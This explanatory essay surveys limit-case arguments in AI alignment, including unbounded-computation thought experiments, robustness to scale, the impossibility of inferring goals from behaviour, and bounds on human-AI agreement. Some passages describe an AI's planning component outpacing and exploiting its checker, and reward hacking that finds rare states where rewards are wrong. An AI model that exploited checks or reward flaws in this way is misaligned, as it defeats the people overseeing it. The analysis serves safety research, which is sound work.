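Yudkowsky concludes that someone who can't describe a program that would solve a problem on an unlimited computer is confused about what solving it involves. *MIRI's Approach* (Soares, 2015), an account of research at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives an example that was unsolved at the time. The task is to program a computer the size of Jupiter to make as much diamond as possible, where diamond means carbon atoms each bonded to four others.

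If the goal were instead to get high scores from an indestructible box, programmers could use AIXI's method. But AIXI's hypotheses predict only observations and rewards. They don't label carbon atoms, so the computer can't count the diamonds in a predicted future, and a bigger computer couldn't either.

A process sometimes produces a working system that nobody could have described in principle. Evolution produced chess players although nothing in the process represented a search tree, and language models have learned to discuss carbon atoms although no programmer told them how to represent one. So people may build a working system without a solution at the limit, but it will be hard to tell whether it works for the right reasons. Soares cites a 2002 experiment in which Bird and Layzell used an evolutionary search program to design a circuit that produced an oscillating signal. One successful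 design used the tracks on the circuit board as a radio receiver and amplified a signal from a nearby computer. It passed the test but would have failed in a room without that computer.

Wentworth (2020) gives a more general version of the argument in *Infinite Data/Compute Arguments in Alignment*. Data and computing power are growing quickly, so researchers can set aside the problems that more of them would solve and concentrate on those that would still be hard. Similarly, someone driving from New York to Los Angeles can plan the route without thinking about petrol stations, because they are everywhere. With an electric car, the driver might have to plan the whole trip around charging stations.

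Wentworth's reasoning depends on the fact that removing a constraint can't make a problem harder. Any program that solves a problem on a laptop would also solve it on an unlimited computer.

The AI researcher Jacob Cannell had questioned this in a reply to Soares, suggesting that extra computing power might make the diamond problem harder, because an AI that predicts the far future in enormous detail needs a goal that makes sense of all that detail. Soares answered that "you can always just... not use it". Kaj Sotala, another commenter, accepted that the problem might get no harder, but thought the assumption could lead researchers to work on the wrong part of it. AIXI can model the whole world at the level of atoms. A limited AI has to switch between rough and detailed models, so its designers need to make sure that "diamond" refers to the same thing in all of them.

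Soares's answer also requires that the people with the problem control the extra computing power. Unlimited computing power makes it harder to encrypt a message securely only if the eavesdropper gets it too. A cipher with a 128-bit key has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible keys. An eavesdropper who tried a trillion keys a second would need about 5 billion billion years, on average, to find the right one, but an unlimited eavesdropper would find it immediately. The cipher is secure in practice even though it fails at the limit. People who check an AI's work are in a similar position to the sender, because more computing power makes the AI more capable but not the people. Failing to check an unlimited AI's work is then a warning, but it doesn't prove that checking a real AI's work is hard.

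### One faulty algorithm or a hard problem

In a comment on Wentworth's post, John Maxwell objected that some failures may be specific to one ideal algorithm. His example was the malign prior, the worry that simulated beings could manipulate a Solomonoff predictor. Current algorithms don't have this problem, and nobody expects to run the ideal one.

Wentworth agreed that the failure of one unlimited algorithm doesn't show that a problem is hard. Designers with unlimited computation can use Solomonoff's method, but they don't have to. If they can avoid the failure by using something else, the problem is easy. It is a candidate for a hard problem only if nobody knows how to solve it, even with unlimited data and computation.

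This answers Maxwell, but "nobody knows a way" may only mean that nobody has found one yet. Poe couldn't see how a machine could play chess, and 114 years later Shannon explained how in a paragraph. An open problem at the limit is therefore poor evidence that research on it will fail, and it is a good reason to do that research.

A solution that requires unlimited computation may have no practical approximation. It is useful to a real agent only where partial work brings partial success. Exhaustive search solves chess and opens a combination lock with a trillion settings. A chess program that searches a tiny part of the tree can still play well, because an extra rook after five moves is a good sign of a win after forty. But someone who tries a millionth of the lock's settings has only a one-in-a-million chance of opening it, because a wrong setting gives no clue to the right one.

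The time an ideal method would take can also make a problem look harder than it is. *Transcomputational Problems*, a blog post on supposed limits to computation, retells Steve Wozniak's story about his first program. The program was meant to move a knight to every square of a chessboard, but before running it he realized that trying every move would take about 10²⁵ years. Brute force is also impractical for testing whether a fairly large number is prime, but mathematicians have much faster methods.

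Yudkowsky warns of two ways models of unlimited agents can fail to address the problem they are meant to clarify. One is to remove the confusing part. For example, a researcher studying how an AI could safely design its successor might let the AI simulate that successor exactly. But an AI can do this only if it is larger than its successor, so each generation would have to be weaker than the last. The other is to hide the confusion in a symbol, as when a formula for an AI's expected reward includes a term for damage to the AI itself, but the researcher has no way to calculate that term. Yudkowsky says one warning sign of either mistake is that the paper was very easy to write.

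### Scaling a design up and down

Garrabrant (2018) turns limit-case reasoning into a test for proposed designs in *Robustness to scale*. A design is robust to scaling up if its safety doesn't depend on the AI being too weak to cause trouble. Like Yudkowsky's omnipotence test, the test involves imagining an extreme case, such as an AI that actually maximizes its objective.

A design that is safe at the limit can also be dangerous before it. Garrabrant describes an AI that does what it predicts people would approve of. If its predictions were perfect, it would do only what those people would approve of, but a weaker version makes errors, and these can compound if it bases predictions on other predictions. If each prediction has an independent 99 percent chance of being right, all 200 predictions in a chain will be right only about 13 percent of the time. Such a design is robust to scaling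 down if it at least fails gracefully when the AI is weaker.

Robustness to relative scale concerns designs whose parts have to keep pace with each other. If one part of an AI suggests plans and another looks for flaws in them, a big improvement in the first part alone could produce plans that exploit the weaknesses of the second.

Some readers thought these last two tests mattered less. One argued that developers can often measure whether a component is well above the level it needs, and that one more training step doesn't make a model much better. Another replied that a model might still learn to suggest plans faster than it learns to check them. In Conjecture's *Robustness to Scaling Down* (2022), the author admits seeing the value of the scaling-down test only recently. Scaling down is also easier to study, because developers can build a weaker version and watch how it fails, whereas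 they can only reason about a much stronger one.

Garrabrant doesn't think a design must pass every test. People may have to rely on systems that aren't very robust, and take care not to push them too far.

### Behaviour can't separate goals from mistakes

Some limits hold no matter what anyone invents. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that nobody can work out what a person wants from their behaviour alone. They describe a person as a reward function R, which contains the person's goals, and a planner p, which turns those goals into behaviour and contains every bias and oversight. An observer sees only the behaviour, p(R).

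Every planner has an opposite, −p, which does with any reward function what p would do with its negative. It follows that

(−p)(−R) = p(−(−R)) = p(R)

In the simplest case, an agent that always picks the action with the highest R behaves exactly like one that has the opposite goal, −R, but always picks the worst action for achieving it.

Consider a chess player who usually plays well but leaves her queen undefended on move 12. At least four explanations fit.

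| What she wants | How she chooses | What an AI serving her goal would do |
|---|---|---|
| To win | Sensibly, with some oversights | Play to win |
| To lose | As if she had the opposite goal | Play to lose |
| To make exactly the moves she makes | Perfectly | Repeat her moves, including the blunder |
| Nothing | By a fixed rule that ignores her goals | Anything at all |

All four explanations predict the same move in every possible position, so we can't tell them apart by watching more games. A Solomonoff predictor could learn to predict her moves with bounded total error and still not reveal whether she wanted to win.

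Acting on the wrong explanation can lead to a large loss. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues, which implies that whatever an AI does, some possible reward function makes its loss at least half of the worst possible loss. Suppose an AI has to press one of two buttons, each worth between −1 and 1 to the person. If it picks one, it could lose 2 compared with the better choice, and even if it flips a coin, it could lose 1 on average.

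When explanations fit equally well, people usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program and show that this preference doesn't help, provided the programming language can express basic operations briefly. A program that scores checkmate as 1 and looks for the highest score is about as long as one that scores it as −1 and looks for the lowest. If one were ten bits shorter, a strict preference for simplicity would favour it by about 1,000 to 1, but the difference in length would come from the language, not the player. The explanations in the last two rows are also close to the simplest possible, because a few lines of code can construct each of them from her behaviour.

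Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, though they call this part a conjecture, that the sensible explanation is more complicated than these because it has to specify each bias precisely. They cite an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seems to have been stronger for chocolate than for wine. The sensible explanation could be long and still be the shortest one that fits, if goals and biases really do produce the behaviour. But even then, the proof would still imply that explaining a player's moves by a wish to lose is about as simple as explaining them by a wish to win.

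The theorem applies to every method of learning from behaviour, however much data and computing power it uses. Asking the player what she wants doesn't automatically avoid it, because speech is behaviour too. If she groans when she loses her queen, someone who thinks she wants to lose can explain the groan by assuming that she is also bad at expressing pleasure.

Yet people infer one another's goals all the time. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share "normative assumptions" about goals and rationality that they didn't learn from observation alone. For instance, we might assume that people's choices serve their goals better than random choices would. This rules out a player who wants to lose or wants nothing, but not one who wanted to give up her queen, so an AI would also need some idea of what a mistake looks like. Armstrong and Mindermann hope that a few such assumptions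 and enough data will resolve the remaining ambiguity.

Better prediction cannot replace these assumptions. In *Preferences as an instinctive stance*, Armstrong explains that the purpose of attributing preferences to people in this work is to satisfy those preferences, not to predict behaviour better. Even if a language model predicted people perfectly, someone would still have to decide which parts of their behaviour to serve and which to correct.

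### How much communication agreement takes

*Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2026) analyzes how much people and AIs must communicate to reach an understanding. The model has N agents, some of them people and some AIs, and M tasks. Each task has D possible states of the world and an objective that scores every state from 0 to 1. The agents start with different beliefs about which state is true and exchange messages about the scores they expect. They agree when, on every task, any two agents' expected scores differ by at most ε, with probability greater than 1 − δ.

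Nayebi proves that there are objectives and starting beliefs for which every possible method of communication needs at least on the order of

M · N² · log(1/ε) bits

Specifying a number between 0 and 1 to within 1 percent takes about seven yes-or-no questions, and halving the permitted error adds one more, so the total grows with log(1/ε). The number of pairs of agents grows roughly as N². The total is proportional to M because, in the hard cases, agreement on one task doesn't help with the next. The table uses 1 for the constant factor that the formula omits, and 0.01 for ε.

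| Tasks | Agents | Minimum communication |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | About 200 bytes |
| 1,000 | 100 | About 8 megabytes |
| 1 | 8 billion | About 53 exabytes, or 6.6 gigabytes per person |
| 2¹⁰⁰ | 2 | About 4 × 10³⁰ bytes |

The minimum is trivial for a few people and a short list of tasks, but prohibitive when the number of tasks or agents is enormous, as it might be if someone tried to give an AI every human value for every situation.

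Nayebi's agents are perfectly rational, have unlimited computing power and never lose a message. Nayebi argues that if agreement is hard for them, it can only be harder for real people and AIs. This is the same reasoning as Wentworth's, but it starts from a proof instead of an unsolved problem.

A stronger bound applies to agents that revise their beliefs gradually and begin by constructing shared starting beliefs in a particular way. For these agents, Dν + log(1/ε) replaces log(1/ε), where ν measures how far apart their beliefs start. With D = 1,000,000 states, ν = 0.1 and ε = 0.01, the minimum is about 15,000 times larger.

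Nayebi also proves that agreement is always possible and takes at most on the order of MN²D + M³N⁷/(ε²δ²) messages. With ten tasks, five agents, 1,000 states and both tolerances at 0.1, that is about 780 billion messages, whereas the general lower bound is about 830 bits. Nayebi describes the bounds as closely matched for some kinds of communication, apart from polynomial terms like the second term above. That term accounts for nearly all of the upper bound in this example, so the theorems give little indication of how much communication a typical agreement would take.

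The figures are far larger when the agents have limited computing power and estimate one another's beliefs by random sampling. Nayebi calculates that two agents with one task, the same starting beliefs and very loose tolerances might need around 10 to the power of 10¹³ steps. But this is an upper limit for one procedure, and a better one might need far fewer.

A separate lower bound implies that two agents who disagree only about a one-in-a-million event will need on the order of a million samples to discover the disagreement. Nayebi concludes from this that reward hacking is "globally inevitable" when there are very many possible states, because people will miss some rare states in which the reward is wrong. The proof supports the claim that random checks can miss such states, but whether a model finds and exploits them depends on how it was trained.

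Despite the word "inevitable," Nayebi's recommendations are practical. Developers should look for a small set of values that most people can accept, use whatever structure the tasks share, and focus their tests on the most dangerous situations instead of spreading them evenly. Deliberately looking for a one-in-a-million failure may reveal it much sooner than waiting for it to turn up.

### When a proof of impossibility doesn't bite

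Nayebi's general lower bound proves that hard cases exist, but not that they are common. Likewise, the theorem about losing half the worst possible amount covers reward functions that no human has ever had.

A bound may also apply only to agents that attempt everything at once. If ten principles determined the right scores for 1,000 tasks, agents could agree on the principles and avoid about 99 percent of the discussion needed to go through every task separately. They would need the full discussion only if the tasks had nothing in common.

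Sometimes a task takes a lot of work only because the answer must be certain. Suppose two people each have a file of a million bits and want to know whether the files are identical. To be certain in every case, they have to exchange about a million bits. But they could agree on a random selection of positions and compare whether each file has an odd or even number of 1s there. If the files differ, this check has a 50 percent chance of revealing it. After 30 checks with fresh selections, the chance of missing a difference is less than one in a billion, and one person has sent the other only 30 bits.

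Rare hard cases matter again when something searches for them, as training can search out a glitch in a reward model. An average over ordinary cases is then the wrong measure, and a worst-case theorem may describe the situation quite well.

### A checklist for limit results

Anyone applying a limit result to a real system can ask four questions about the result. The table lists the answers for exhaustive chess search and the two impossibility results.

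| Question | Exhaustive chess search | Goals from behaviour alone | Agreement by communication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it cover every agent or one design? | One design, and others need far less computation | Every method that adds no assumptions about people | Every method of communication |
| Is there a rate? | Yes, about 10¹²⁰ variations | No, because more data never helps | Yes, but the upper and lower bounds can be far apart |
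| Is the relevant case typical? | Yes, the cost applies to an ordinary game | Yes, the ambiguity affects any behaviour | Unknown, because the proof shows only that hard cases exist |
| Can people undo harm that comes before the limit? | Yes, they can start another game | Only if they can correct the AI after it acts on a wrong goal | Only if the AI waits for agreement before doing anything irreversible |

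A guarantee that an agent will eventually perform well, with no limit on how long that takes, is less useful the more harm the agent can do in the meantime. A chess program with this guarantee can lose a million games first without harming anyone. The same guarantee would be of little use for an AI that ran a power grid, since it could cause a fatal blackout on its first day.
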